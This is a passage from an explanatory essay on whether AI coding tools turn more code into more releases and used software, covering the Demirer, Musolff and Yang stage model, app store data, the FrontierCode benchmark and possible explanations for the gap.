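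The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden disasters but much less so about slower damage, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and code that is merely hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. The overload on reviewers is evidence for one part of Kleppmann's forecast, that companies will want something like a proof to replace human review. But reviewers also decide whether a change is a good idea, which a proof can't do.

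### From lines of code to releases

A merged change is still not a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier.

Together, autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises and agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180 per cent. Releases (packaged versions for users) rose by only 30 per cent.

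These two figures slightly overstate the gap. The 30 per cent figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent. The release figure also excludes developers who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool, so it misses anyone whose first release AI made possible. And a team that publishes monthly may put three times as much into each version without publishing more often.

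Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and people put in the same effort, output rises by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input rises by one per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more input can make up for a shortage of human effort. For example, if every change needs an hour of human review, σ is zero, and writing more changes without adding reviewers does not increase output. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s.

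The values that best fit the results for autocomplete are about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes the bottleneck tighter than Amdahl's law would. Doubling the input to a stage then raises its output by 43 per cent, and unlimited input raises it by only 59 per cent. The third column below applies the formula stage by stage, starting from the measured increase in lines of code:

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the model | Supervised agents, measured |
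|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | Starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

With these values, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent if nothing else changed. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, so if the model is right, they must also have helped with later stages, which supports the objection to Brooks. But Demirer and colleagues chose two values to match five results, and the same pattern would appear if releases simply got bigger.

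The two studies also differ on why the gains grow. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect rose sharply when a better model, Opus 4.5, came out. In the other study, He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out, though the gain did grow with use. Their test was weak because so few developers at the company still worked without AI. The difference matters for forecasts because better models reach everyone quickly, while each company has to build up its own experience.

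### Does anyone use the new software?

The extra code has reached the app stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. After a long decline, Google's store recovered from 42,000 new apps a month to about 60,000.

People did not use more new software as a result. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent during 2025.

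Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the new apps don't match people's tastes any better, which goes slightly too far. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. A few people may also be getting an app that suits them perfectly. Programs that people write for themselves, or for one office, never appear in an app store.

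### Would a maintainer accept it?

Poor quality could explain why so much code never becomes a useful product. Programming benchmarks have usually counted a change as correct if it passed tests. But a change can pass every test and still be one no sensible maintainer would accept, perhaps because it duplicates existing code or breaks the project's conventions.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure this. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped write the first version, at about 40 hours per task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how an agent works alone on a real problem from a real project. Its change must pass hidden tests and meet a maintainer's list of requirements, which covers whether it behaves correctly, leaves other features working and follows the project's style.

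Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on it, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. The result shows that writing code good enough to merge is still difficult for even the best models. The tasks are hard, though, so the score doesn't mean that half of all AI-written changes are bad.

Rejected changes also use up reviewers' time. If a maintainer accepts one change in two and each takes an hour to review, every accepted change takes two hours of review. Raising the acceptance rate to nine in ten cuts that to about 67 minutes. Better models can therefore reduce the review bottleneck even if nobody reviews faster.

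### Review, demand, lag or quality?

Two gaps separate the software people write from the software people use, one between code and releases and another between releases and users. Slow review can help explain the first gap but not the second, because an app in the store has already been through its developers' review.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Finished changes wait in a queue | Give some teams extra reviewers, chosen at random, and compare their releases |
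| Demand | Good new software fails to find users too | Advertise a random selection of new apps and see who installs them |
| Lag | Releases and use catch up later | Follow the projects and apps of 2025 for several years |
| Quality | People try new software and abandon it, or it fails more often | Compare crashes, complaints and deletions per user for apps from before and after 2025 |
| Counting | Each release contains more than before | Count the features and fixes in each release |

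There is good evidence that review is a bottleneck, but merged changes still doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, because it let machines do more of the reviewing. Nobody knows whether its customers got twice as many useful features. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people for the later stages, such as merging and maintenance. If review and coordination are the problem, companies that do this should outperform those that only buy more AI.

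A lag is also plausible. The effect on releases grew gradually after developers adopted agents, and the app data cover little more than a year of their use. Factories took far longer than that to get the full benefit of power looms.

Weak demand and poor quality are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either could cause low use. Advertising a random selection of apps would help distinguish them. If people install and keep the advertised apps, the apps were good and just hard to find. If they install the apps but soon delete them, poor quality is the more likely problem. If they see the ads but install nothing, they probably have enough apps already, as people eventually had enough cotton cloth.
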